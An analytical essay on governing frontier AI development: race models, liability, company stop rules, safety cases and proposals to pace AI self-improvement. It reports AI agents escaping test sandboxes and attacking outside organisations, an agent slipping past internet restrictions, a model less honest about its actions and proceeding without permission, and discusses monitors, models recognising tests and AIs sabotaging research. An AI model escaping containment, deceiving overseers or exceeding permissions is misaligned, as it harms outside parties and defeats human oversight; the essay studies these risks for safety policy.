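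Real auditors, unlike Gan's, might cause delays. If an auditor finds a serious fault, the board committee has to make sure someone fixes it, which could hold up a release. The size of this effect will depend on the boards, because the companies did not commit to stopping at any particular test result, and some developers have already weakened earlier promises of that kind.

### Does safety research invite more risk?

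Risk compensation is the tendency to behave less carefully when an activity becomes safer. In 1975 Sam Peltzman argued that American drivers had cancelled the benefit of safer cars by driving more dangerously. Later studies have mostly found a smaller effect. AI companies may similarly treat better safety methods as permission to go faster.

The companies in Gan's model partly offset improvements in safety research by racing harder. If safety research becomes 25% more productive and no company changes speed, the probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 63%. But the companies raise their research share from 50% to 61%, so the probability falls only to 66%. This cancels about a quarter of the improvement, and up to a third when the improvement is larger. The companies also race harder when safety research becomes 25% *less* productive, because waiting then adds too little safety, so their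 racing is not simply a response to feeling safe.

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, faster progress on safety favours restraint. Firms run no risk at or below the safety threshold, so when the threshold rises faster, they can grow faster without danger and have less reason to exceed it. In Gan's model, by contrast, companies always run some risk, and better safety research can reduce what they gain from waiting another month. The effect in practice may depend on whether safety research can show that a given level of capability is safe or can only make disaster less likely. Weil thinks nobody yet knows how to make arbitrarily capable systems safe, which is closer to Gan's assumption.

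Even so, safety research lowers the overall risk in Gan's model after companies react to it. Companies may also do too little of it. Weil (2024) points out in *The limits of liability* that safety findings are hard to keep secret and rivals can use them for free, so the company that pays for them gets only part of the benefit. He suggests public subsidies and prizes, which would make safety research cheaper for companies but wouldn't change the contest between them.

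### Losses too large to pay

Weil sees the externality as the central problem and would address it mainly through tort law, under which injured people can sue for damages. He favours strict liability, which makes a company pay for the harm it causes even if it took reasonable care. Courts already apply this rule to blasting with dynamite. Strict liability would give developers a reason to look for new safety methods, whereas a duty of reasonable care only requires established ones.

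Weil wants courts to make companies pay for the risk of a catastrophe when a near miss occurs, because after a catastrophe a bankrupt company could not pay and the courts might have stopped working. In his example, an AI system that runs a drug trial deceives people into taking part, and 100 of them each suffer $100,000 in harm. The court also finds that using the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion, an expected loss of $2 billion. It would then divide that $2 billion among the victims as punitive damages, giving each $20 million in addition to compensation.

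American courts usually award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, and are reluctant to make them many times larger than the compensation. In the example, the punitive damages are 200 times larger. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024), a proposal for government insurance, objects that the method has no precedent, may violate the constitutional right to due process, and works only if there are smaller harms that reliably accompany catastrophic risk.

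The method also depends on how often a near miss leads to a lawsuit. If only one in ten equally risky cases led to one, a company would expect to pay $200 million for a risk worth $2 billion. The court could compensate by raising the award to $20 billion, but many companies couldn't pay that. If no near misses occur, the company never pays. In a comment on his summary, *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil accepts that companies might concentrate on preventing the small accidents that lead to lawsuits and do little about the catastrophic risk behind them. He would tie the damages closely to harms whose prevention also makes a catastrophe less likely.

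Compulsory insurance would make companies pay earlier. Weil proposes that the required coverage grow with a model's dangerous capabilities. A developer that could not get insurance or raise enough money to cover itself would not be allowed to deploy the system. He rejects a liability cap like the one in the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which limited what American nuclear companies had to pay after an accident and left larger losses to the public. He argues that the cap does less harm in nuclear power than it would in AI because regulators know how to make a nuclear plant safe.

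### Who would rescue an AI company?

In November 2025 OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, told a Wall Street Journal conference that a government "backstop", or guarantee, could help finance the company's spending on chips and data centres. She soon withdrew the remark. David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, ruled out a federal bailout, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that the company neither had nor wanted government guarantees for its data centres.

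A government loan guarantee would encourage haste by making borrowing cheaper. A lender that wants an expected return of 4% and sees a 10% chance of losing the whole loan has to charge about 15.6% interest, since 1.04/0.9 ≈ 1.156. If the government promises to repay the loan when the borrower defaults, the lender can charge 4%. Some data centres that would be unprofitable at 15.6% would then look worth building, while taxpayers carried the risk.

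Sacks argued that the United States could let an AI company fail because it had at least five major ones, and others would take its place. Having more competitors can therefore make a rescue seem less likely, even as it intensifies the race. But lenders may not believe a government that says it won't rescue a company. In September 2008 the US government let the investment bank Lehman Brothers fail, and a day later it rescued the insurer AIG. A government might change its mind in the same way if several AI companies with connected debts got into trouble together.

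A guarantee for lenders is different from public help after an AI disaster. Altman told the economist Tyler Cowen in an interview that the government would end up as the insurer of last resort if something went catastrophically wrong. He later explained that he meant harm on a scale only a government could handle, such as a huge cyberattack, and that he did not want the government to write insurance policies for AI companies. Victims will need this help whether or not anyone has promised it. A government could limit the moral hazard by charging developers for the risk in advance, though no charge could cover a catastrophe that killed everyone.

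### Reputation and customers

Companies also have reasons to be careful. A developer can lose a large contract if its chatbot leaks a client's records, and a hospital or a bank may pay more for a system it trusts. Gan leaves out income from customers during the race, so he omits some of the most obvious rewards for care. His companies still have to consider their own survival, but they can't win business by being safer than their rivals.

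Customers can reward only the safety they can see. They notice when a system gives wrong answers or exposes their data, but they can't judge whether its developer tested it long enough for a rare catastrophic fault. Independent audits could help them judge this. According to Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs*, the Accord is meant to give customers and the public more confidence in advanced AI. But Gan notes that it doesn't require companies to publish the audit results, so customers may be unable to tell which companies are careful.

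Customers could also slow the race if they could easily switch to a later, safer product, because being first would matter less. When Gan halves the effect of a head start on the odds of winning, three racing companies spend 8% of their compute on capability research instead of 50%. The takeoff period lasts 29 months, and the probability of catastrophe falls to 49%. Long contracts and data that customers can't take with them would make an early lead more valuable.

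## Stop rules inside AI companies

A stop rule is a company's advance commitment to halt training or release when a stated condition is met. A company that expects to be tempted to hurry can use one to decide what would count as a bad result before it has a product to sell or a launch date to meet.

METR proposed in 2023 that developers publish commitments of this kind. Its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counts twelve such policies, the first from September 2023. The policies typically call for testing during training, before release and afterwards, and they let the company revise its rules as it learns more about the risks.

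### The parts of a stop rule

Suppose a developer worries that a model could help people with no training in biology make a weapon. It sets a capability threshold, such as novices being able to use the model to plan the work as well as a trained biologist. It then needs a test for whether a model has reached the threshold, and required safeguards, such as filters that block dangerous answers and strong protection against theft. If a model reaches the threshold before the safeguards are ready, the developer halts training or withholds the model. Someone also needs the power to enforce the halt when colleagues want to go ahead.

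A stop rule fails if any one part fails. Suppose testers recognise a dangerous model, reviewers spot a weak safeguard, and managers obey the rule, each 80% of the time. If these chances are independent, the company stops a dangerous and poorly protected model only about half the time (0.8³ ≈ 0.51). Perfect tests would raise that to 64%.

The threshold also has to leave room for growth between tests. If an ability doubles every *D* months, and *T* months can pass between one test and a halt based on the next, the ability can grow by a factor of 2^(*T*/*D*) in the meantime. A company that wants to stop before level *L* therefore has to stop at

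*L* / 2^(*T*/*D*).

METR's time horizon has doubled roughly every four months. Suppose a company regards a horizon of 32 hours as dangerous, tests every three months, and needs another month to study the results and act. It has to stop at 16 hours, the point above which METR considers its own measurements unreliable, or risk passing 32 hours before it can act. If the company could test continuously and halt within a week, it could safely continue to nearly 31 hours.

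### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels, loosely based on the safety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous microbes, and required stronger safeguards at each higher level. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, describes the accompanying commitment to pause development. According to the original wording, quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if scaling outran Anthropic's ability to follow its safety procedures.

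In May 2025 Anthropic could not rule out that its new model, Claude Opus 4, had reached its threshold for help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, so it released the model with its third level of safeguards. The rule probably helped, because engineers knew they would need those safeguards and built them in time. But the case doesn't show what Anthropic would have done if the safeguards had still been a year away.

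Anthropic removed the promise in version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect on 24 February 2026. The new version sets out recommendations for the whole industry, a Frontier Safety Roadmap, and Risk Reports with provisions for external review. An appendix covers commitments that relate to competitors. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (February 2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

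Anthropic (2026) said the new version came from more than two years' experience with the policy's benefits and shortcomings. It also told Business Insider that "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation were reasons for the change, and Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* repeats both.

The argument from competition has some force. In Gan's model of the race, one company that slows down alone achieves only about a quarter of the reduction in risk that a common rule would bring, though that is still worth having. Committing to pause only with a significant lead also creates a problem. A company that is far ahead loses little by pausing, but Armstrong and colleagues found that precautions weaken when the leading teams can see that they are close to each other. Nobody has a significant lead in a close race, so the commitment would lapse when it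 is most needed.

Critics mostly complained of a breach of trust. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many outsiders who follow the company closely believe it broke its commitments, and that some now think no AI company's safety promises are worth anything. In a forum thread, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one commenter recalls Anthropic employees explaining on more than a dozen occasions that the policy bound the company in advance, as Ulysses had himself tied to the mast. Nobody else can check those private conversations, but the word "requires" in the 2023 text also suggests that the policy was binding.

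The policy has kept changing. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on 8 July, less than five months after version 3.0, and still has the appendix on competitors. Frequent revision lets a company fix the mistakes that early safety rules are bound to contain. But a rule hardly binds a company that can loosen it as soon as it becomes inconvenient. One compromise would be to let stricter rules take effect at once and looser ones after a wait of, say, six months.

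### When a rival goes first

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* makes the company's rules conditional on what competitors do. It covers severe harm, defined as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It sets two thresholds for dangerous abilities, High and Critical. A model at the High level needs safeguards before release, and one at the Critical level also needs them during development.

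If another developer releases a system at one of these levels without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements. It must first confirm that this has happened and announce the change publicly. It must also judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

Whether such a change is reasonable depends on the kind of danger. Suppose a rival's system has a 10% chance of causing a disaster. If the danger is that criminals will use it to plan an attack, a second system with the same abilities adds little, because the criminals already have the first. If the danger is that the system itself gets out of control, the second system is a separate hazard, and an independent 10% chance from it would raise the chance of at least one disaster to 19% (1 − 0.9²).

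OpenAI's clause is therefore easier to defend for misuse than for loss of control. In both cases, the least careful developer's safeguards become the minimum for OpenAI's, and OpenAI decides for itself whether its own are still above that minimum.

### The halts of July to September 2026

The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 had escaped from their test environment. They also attacked other organisations. Google, Meta and Anthropic have disclosed that their systems also escaped from tests and attacked outside computers, according to a New York Times report carried by DT Next, *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn't Doing Enough About Security*.

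OpenAI first stopped using its frontier models in its research clusters for any work that let them execute code or use tools with internet access. It later built a more secure way to run code and assessed each kind of work before allowing that work to resume. In August it announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning for its latest models intended for release. In this kind of training, a model attempts tasks and a program rewards successes. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) attributes the pause to the Hugging Face incident and to early evidence that a coming model, Astra, might reach the Critical threshold for hacking ability.

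OpenAI kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold for longer while it did smaller runs to see how models behaved and whether its safeguards worked. It restarted the largest run on 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (September 2026). A few days later it confirmed that Astra was at the Critical level, and on 3 September it began releasing the model with limits on hacking requests.

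Anthropic disclosed in July that its models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026), it reported halting external evaluations of hacking ability and pausing its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks.

OpenAI stopped again in September, this time pausing training of its most capable models, after an agent got through a gap in its internet restrictions and sent questions to a public chatbot. Days later it cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a different model. Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* quotes a Wall Street Journal interview in which Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, explained that the model was less honest with users than its predecessor about what it had done. It was also more likely to continue tasks without asking permission, sometimes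 using outside tools when this might be unsafe.

| What the company halted | What came before | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: research work that let frontier models run code or reach the internet | Hugging Face incident, July | Resumed case by case; much of it still paused in mid-August |
| OpenAI: reinforcement learning for models intended for release | The incident and early evidence about Astra | Two weeks |
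| OpenAI: largest planned reinforcement learning run | The same | Until 28 August |
| Anthropic: external hacking evaluations and riskier training environments | Breaches of three organisations during tests | Several weeks |
| OpenAI: training of its most capable models | An agent reached a public chatbot, September | End date unclear |
| OpenAI: release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Poor results in internal tests | Cancelled, though OpenAI hoped to train further models from the same base |

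By December, OpenAI had not clearly announced an end to the September pause. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, lists pausing internal training among the ways the company is pacing its models. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted news summary from 1 December, refers to the pause in the past tense and reports OpenAI's view that the pause hurt its competitive position.

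These interruptions were short compared with the pace of scaling. At the recent growth rate, the compute in the largest training runs increases by about 6% in two weeks. The August pause may have given engineers enough time to repair their test environments, but it gave legislators and the public almost no time.

### Before or after the harm?

The first halts came after the harm, and apparently after a warning. According to DT Next, two OpenAI employees emailed executives months before the incident to warn that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible to release the models on time, and nobody added security measures. An OpenAI spokesman responded that the company takes such reports seriously and has internal channels for them. If the employees' account is right, the company learned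 of the danger in time but had no rule requiring anyone to act on it.

A capability threshold might not have helped, because the agents did their damage while OpenAI was still measuring what they could do. A better rule would have set conditions for testing hacking ability, such as having a monitor watching and a person available to shut the agents down. In August, eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that OpenAI was preparing a new version of its safety rules.

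OpenAI has since adopted a more specific stop rule. Software now inspects what OpenAI's models do during training and tests that involve tools, and passes suspicious cases to automated investigators. The company aims to send an alert within 30 minutes. If the alert concerns a critical security boundary and staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that it is false, they are expected to pause the activity. Help Net Security reports that the monitoring adds about 20% to the compute needed to run the models it covers.

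This rule has a clear condition and puts the burden of proof on people who want to continue, but it can take up to an hour to work. An agent that acts once every ten seconds takes 360 actions in an hour, and a thousand such agents take 360,000. That may be acceptable if the sandbox, the sealed environment in which the agents work, still contains them. If they are already outside it, staff will need a much faster way to cut them off.

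The two later cases are more encouraging. OpenAI paused training in September after an agent broke a boundary without causing damage comparable to the July attack, so the company was reacting to something closer to a near miss. It also cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra before any customer had used it. But Sam Altman described the cancellation as part of the "normal course" of business, since the model would not have been good for users, and a company doesn't need a stop rule to withhold a product that customers would dislike. A stop rule is most valuable when a model is dangerous and would sell well, and the cancellation is little evidence of what OpenAI would do in that case.

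The halts show that a frontier developer can sometimes stop. They are weaker evidence for rules made in advance, because in most cases executives decided to stop after something had gone wrong. The restrictions on Astra come closest to applying such a rule. OpenAI had set the Critical threshold more than a year earlier, and when early tests suggested that Astra might reach it, the company tightened its controls and limited what the released model would do.

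### The Moral Check

Amin and colleagues want to limit how much managers can decide under pressure. Their Strategic AI Governance Ex-Ante Framework (SAGE-X) places four gates between a plan for a model and its release.

1. Intent verification comes before training. The developer writes down what the model is for, what it must not do and which values it will put first. An independent oversight board has to approve the document before the company allocates any compute.
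2. Training calibration requires a recorded reason and a named person behind every safety constraint. The model also needs at least 75 points out of 100 for justification.
3. In the adversarial sandbox, a separate team attacks the model. At most 5% of the attacks may succeed, and the developer needs at least 75 points for foresight, which covers how well it has predicted possible failures.
4. At the final gate, the company calculates a Moral Check Index. It may release the model only if the index is at least 80 and the model has not crossed any critical red line.

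The lead AI safety engineer, the oversight board and the chief compliance officer then sign with cryptographic keys. Without their signatures, the company's servers will not run the model for customers. After release, software monitors the model for changes in behaviour and can return customers to an earlier version.

The formula for the index is

MCI = *G* × (0.35 *S*₁ + 0.35 *S*₂ + 0.30 *S*₃),

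where *S*₁ is the score for foresight, *S*₂ the score for justification, and *S*₃ the score for continuous auditing. *G* is 1 if the model has crossed no critical red line and 0 if it has crossed even one. Amin and colleagues give an example with scores of 82, 88 and 79:

0.35 × 82 + 0.35 × 88 + 0.30 × 79 = 28.7 + 30.8 + 23.7 = 83.2.

The model passes. If testers then get it to explain how to make a biological weapon, *G* and the index both become 0, however good the other scores are.

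Multiplying by *G* is sound because an ordinary average would give a respectable 75 to a model that scored 100 on three criteria and 0 on weapons. The framework also keeps a model locked until the right people approve it, so those who want to release it have to make the case. According to the employees, people at OpenAI who wanted more caution had to persuade executives to slow down.

### Problems with the index

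The weights are harder to defend. Amin and colleagues acknowledge that the weights are value judgements that each sector should adapt, but they don't explain why they chose 0.35, 0.35 and 0.30. The choice can decide whether a model passes. A model with scores of 75, 75 and 90 gets 79.5 and fails, but with equal weights it would get 80 and pass.

They also claim that the index makes it impossible to offset a safety weakness with strengths elsewhere, but this is true only of the red lines. The minimum scores limit offsetting but still allow some of it. A developer that scores only 75 for foresight can reach 80 overall by scoring 85 for justification and 80 for auditing.

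The test of foresight is too easy. It uses the Brier score, the average of (*f* − *o*)², where *f* is the forecast probability of an event and *o* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and any score up to 0.25 passes in SAGE-X. A forecaster who gives every event a 50% chance scores (0.5)² = 0.25 whatever happens, and so passes without knowing anything about the events.

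The limit is even weaker for rare dangers. Suppose a developer lists 100 possible failures, forecasts a zero chance for each, and five of them happen. Its Brier score is 0.05, far better than the limit, although it predicted none of the five. A stricter test would compare the developer with someone who knew only the average rate of failure. That person would forecast 5% for everything and score 0.0475, slightly better than the developer. Timing is also a problem, because the framework calls for forecasts before training begins, and nobody can score them until the outcomes are known.

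The limit on successful attacks has a similar weakness. If each attack has an independent 5% chance of success, an attacker who tries 14 times has about an even chance of getting through at least once. The framework allows no breach of its red lines, but it doesn't specify how many attacks the testers must try, so a company that tests less is more likely to pass. If one attack in a thousand would make a model cross a red line, a team that tries 1,000 attacks has a 63% chance of finding one that does, and a team that tries 100 has a chance of less than 10%.

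An auditor would also have trouble telling what the rules are. In one place the pass mark for justification is 80 instead of 75. Elsewhere the four gates have different names and functions, and only two parties sign the release. A company with an index of 70 belongs to a tier named "Strategic Ex-Ante Certified" but is not allowed to release its model. Better editing could fix these problems, but the framework is supposed to be enforced exactly and automatically, which requires exact rules.

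### The evidence behind it

Nobody has tested SAGE-X in a company. Amin and colleagues call for field studies that would compare incidents at organisations with and without such gates. Until someone runs these studies, the claim that the framework makes fast development safe is a hypothesis. Amin and colleagues also concede that testing can't anticipate every attack, and that small companies may struggle with the administrative work.

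The literature review meant to support the framework is also inconsistent, giving two incompatible accounts of how it reached 518 records. Its table of database searches lists 589 records, or 518 after duplicates were removed. Its description of the selection process starts with 4,286 records, of which 2,914 were unique, and reaches 518 only after titles and abstracts were screened.

The review then excludes 388 of the 518 studies and gives two breakdowns of the exclusions, each adding up to 388. One is by content, including 142 studies with no concrete technical controls and 86 from vendors without peer review. The other is by quality, with 286 studies of moderate quality and 102 of low quality. A study can be both off topic and poor, but *The Moral Check* doesn't explain how the two breakdowns fit together. The last search took place on 31 January 2026, yet the review draws on later publications,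 including one dated 2027. The excluded works also include 118 that proposed a design without empirical validation, a description that fits SAGE-X as well.

These faults make it unwise to rely on the review's broad findings, such as its claim that compliance paperwork barely correlates with safety. They don't affect the logic of the gates, which readers can judge for themselves.

Another weakness is that Amin and colleagues treat the Hugging Face incident mainly as a leak of secrets, and so argue that signed releases would prevent such problems. OpenAI, by contrast, wrote in its November post that the incident showed why developers should not rely on sandboxing alone to contain highly capable models. Stolen credentials may have helped the agents, but the main failure was in containment during a test. Requiring a signature before release would not have stopped the agents, because they had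 not been released. The third gate of SAGE-X could create the same danger, because it puts a powerful model in a sandbox and assumes that the sandbox will contain it.

### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Aviation and nuclear power rely on them. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed them for AI, arguing that developers should be able to explain why a system is safe enough to develop as well as to deploy. In *Safety Cases*, a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, Hilton, Buhl and colleagues also see them as a way to show decision-makers that a system is safe, but leave open many questions about method.

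For a training run, the main claim might be that the agents can't harm computers outside the company. The developer could support it by claiming that the agents have no route to the internet, and that if they find one, a monitor will detect them and staff will stop them in time. Each claim needs evidence, such as the results of deliberate attempts to escape. A critic can then challenge particular steps, which is much more to work with than an index of 83.2. For example, the critic could show that the monitor has never been used on a model this capable.

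A safety case can still give false confidence if its parts share a weakness. Suppose the sandbox and the monitor each fail 10% of the time. If the failures are independent, both fail only 1% of the time. But if in 5% of cases a single cause defeats both, such as a model that recognises how the developer tests it, the combined failure rate is about 6% (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.01). Amin and colleagues similarly argue that an AI system and the AI system evaluating it may have the same blind spots if their training was similar, so their agreement proves little.

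People who write safety cases can also assume from the start that the system is safe. In 2006 a British Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. The aircraft had a safety case, but Charles Haddon-Cave's official inquiry, *The Nimrod Review* (2009), found that the people who prepared it had assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway and had missed serious dangers. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes the debate about safety cases for frontier AI as still in its early stages. AI developers have much less experience with their systems than the Royal Air Force had with the Nimrod, which it had flown for over 30 years.

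### OpenAI's proposal

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally these would be full safety cases, but OpenAI calls this an "aspirational north star" because new and unexpected behaviour at each level of capability makes it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power.

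A Chinese news report, Bu Shuqing's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, gives the details. The documents should cover how training discourages bad behaviour, how the sandbox contains the model, and how monitors watch it. Developers would look for training tasks that reward cheating, and for signs that a model behaves differently when it recognises a test. They would keep tamper-proof records of the agents' actions. If staff don't respond to a priority alert within a set time, the training run pauses automatically.

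Someone outside the training team writes a dissenting report that looks for flaws in the argument, and the team has to answer it. The case then goes to senior leaders, including the heads of research and safety and the chief scientist, each of whom can veto the run. If someone later discovers a problem that undermines the case, such as a new security hole, the company pauses every run that depends on that case. After a serious incident, the company investigates the cause and publishes its findings.

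This proposal addresses the July incident better than SAGE-X does, because it covers training and testing as well as release. The dissenting report is also a sensible precaution against the kind of mistake behind the Nimrod safety case. The proposal's main drawback is that the people with a veto are all company executives, and three executives who share the same information and launch date may well make the same mistake. SAGE-X gives one of its three signatures to an independent board, whereas OpenAI's board committee would have access to the safety case but no veto of its own at this stage.

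Mowshowitz doubts that the proposal would be enough but thinks that, if fully implemented, it would put OpenAI far ahead of current practice. By November the company had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model moved from research to internal use, and again before public release. It also said that frontier training should take place without live internet access. OpenAI says its Safety Advisory Group "may" review these decisions and a board committee may oversee them, so it is unclear how often anyone outside the research organisation will look at them.

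### Who can enforce a halt?

A veto or a dissenting report is useful only if people feel free to use it. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed the safety researchers Jasmine Wang, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, who had helped write the British paper on safety cases. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'* reports that the company accused them of mishandling sensitive information and denied that their safety concerns had played any part. The researchers warned that the dismissals could discourage others from speaking openly. Outsiders can't tell who is right about the reasons, but a junior employee who has to write the next dissenting report will know about the dismissals either way.

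David Robinson, who led the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, left the company and argued in an essay that its launches follow one another too quickly to allow enough care. The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* summarises his view that the problem is the culture more than any missing rule. He wants AI companies to work like nuclear plants and busy airports, where backup systems keep one person's error from becoming a disaster. But rules can support such a culture. The employees who warned about monitoring would have been in a stronger position if they could have pointed to a rule that the tests were breaking.

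The law can provide some of the enforcement that companies lack. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, explains how the company's practices meet California's frontier AI law and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models. Its risk assessments cover models that OpenAI has released and, in some cases, models it uses internally, where the concern is that they might get around human oversight. If a large developer fails to follow its own published framework, California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. The developer may still change the framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons for the change.

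A fine of that size is unlikely to determine whether a company halts a training run. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024, or nearly $14 million a day. The maximum fine for one violation equals less than two hours of that spending.

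## Rules that limit the speed of frontier development

Many people inside AI companies would prefer a limit that binds all developers over promises that each company can rewrite. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier developers signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the US government to support international work on the technical methods and institutions needed to control the pace of automated AI development.

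The statement's signatories want the option to slow development later, but they don't ask anyone to slow down yet. They want this option because companies may be close to automating AI research, and each company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone. The signatories include the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta and co-founders of Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

In their published comments, signatories disagree about what should happen next. Leo Gao of OpenAI wants developers to coordinate to slow the race. Ilya Sutskever, who runs Safe Superintelligence, thinks pacing works only if it is international, and that doing it badly could make things worse. John Schulman of Thinking Machines wants companies to start designing the mechanisms before the government gets involved. All three could support a request for tools, but a law would have to specify who slows down and when.

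### From a statement to dates

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also signed, and in September he called for an actual slowdown. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives two reasons. The first is that AI had advanced much faster since about the summer because it increasingly helps to build its own successors, which is known as recursive self-improvement. The second is the Hugging Face incident. Amodei feared that within six to twelve months a similar but more capable swarm of agents could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

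Amodei thinks a slowdown in 2023 would have made little sense, because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous behaviour. He believes an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the risk. Besides outside evaluators, he wants companies in democracies to agree on limits to the rate of progress, and governments to seek a wider agreement. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes him as saying that laws take time while AI moves quickly, so companies should set voluntary standards while legislation is under way. He also warned that some forms of coordination would be legally difficult without government support, presumably because competition law restricts agreements between rivals.

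Elon Musk endorsed the essay but, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, doubted that research would slow. He thought companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. This would do little about the dangers Amodei describes, because a company can use a model to build its successor without releasing it, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face were still in testing.

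On 30 November Amodei said that Anthropic had delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and would wait longer if its safety and security work was not ready. Anthropic also adopted a 14-day wait before any new frontier model may help develop later ones, according to Global News' *Anthropic looks to put 'speed limit' on AI improving itself, CEO says*. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposes legislation that would set a speed limit on self-improvement, with a suggested wait of 60 to 90 days. He still considers a full pause infeasible and undesirable.

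If each generation of models must wait before it can contribute to the next, a 14-day wait allows at most 26 generations a year, and a wait of 60 to 90 days allows four to six. For a developer that needs three months per generation, a 14-day wait adds at most 15% to that time. If AI cut the three months to two weeks, the same wait would double the time per generation. Anthropic's rule therefore slows development very little today, but it would have a greater effect in the runaway acceleration that Amodei fears.

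These commitments bind only Anthropic. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) notes that Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. The White House Accord sets no speed limit, and President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI wins", as *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports. Some members of Congress want to go much further than Amodei. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI too powerful for humans to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*.

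### Four rules and how to enforce them

A call to slow AI development leaves open what companies would have to do less of. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August 2026, describes four rules the US government could impose on its own. The group spent about a week on them and presents them as tentative.

| Rule | Example | What a regulator has to observe |
|---|---|---|
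| Pause | All compute serves customers | That no compute trains or improves models |
| Minimum compute shares | 70% for customers and 25% for published safety research | How companies use their compute, and whether they publish the safety work |
| Lag on research models | Only models that finished training at least nine months ago may help with AI research | Which models companies use for research |
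| Risk ceiling | At most a 1% risk of existential catastrophe per company per month | The risk itself, as outside assessors estimate it |

A pause is the easiest of these rules to start and to check. Companies would keep earning money from existing models but could not train better ones. They could still stockpile training data and find cheaper ways to run the models. The AI Futures Project regards a pause as a stopgap until the government is ready to enforce something better.

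Requiring companies to reserve minimum shares of their compute for customers and safety lets some capability research continue. With 70% reserved for customers and 25% for safety, a company has 5% left for making models stronger. It could cheat by having a friendly customer use the reserved compute to generate training data and send it back. The AI Futures Project would therefore forbid companies to buy AI-generated data or train on their customers' data, and would put auditors inside the companies to check that they comply.

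The share of compute reserved for safety research is harder to enforce, because much research makes models both safer and more capable. The proposal requires companies to publish the code and results of this work, so that auditors don't have to separate the two. A company that used the compute for capability research would pay the whole cost and share the benefit with every competitor. But companies won't want to run safety experiments on their best models if they must publish how those models work, so the research could become less relevant. The AI Futures Project would start at about 5%, low enough to do no great harm if companies misused it, and raise the share once the rules worked. It returned to this approach in November with a more concrete proposal for reallocating compute.

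A lag slows self-improvement by preventing developers from using their newest models for research. It also lets the public use each model before it helps build the next one, and delays when an AI could sabotage research or train its successor to share its own goals. People who doubt that self-improvement will be fast have less reason to object, because the rule does little if they are right. Anthropic's 14-day wait is a short version of this rule, but it exempts safety work, so someone has to judge what counts as safety work, and mandatory publication was meant to avoid that judgement.

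Under the lag rule, a model that companies may not use for AI research today becomes legal in nine months, so the limit rises with the frontier. A government could instead fix a capability threshold and forbid companies to use any model above it for AI research. This restriction would tighten as models improved, and the AI Futures Project thinks a permanent threshold would be workable within one country only if it were fairly high.

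In principle, the group prefers a risk ceiling to the other rules. Several outside organisations would estimate how much danger each company's operations pose over a given period, and the government would cap a weighted average of their estimates. A company could comply by slowing down, by choosing a less efficient but safer design, or by withdrawing a model found to misbehave. It could go ahead with a more capable model if it could show that the model was safe.

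A ceiling of 1% a month on each company's risk of causing a catastrophe is lenient. If three companies operated at that limit for 18 months, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 42% (1 − 0.99⁵⁴). For comparison, the AI Futures Project cites American aviation rules, which allow a catastrophic failure about once in a billion flight hours. Even so, the group thinks 1% might be extremely difficult to achieve during rapid self-improvement.

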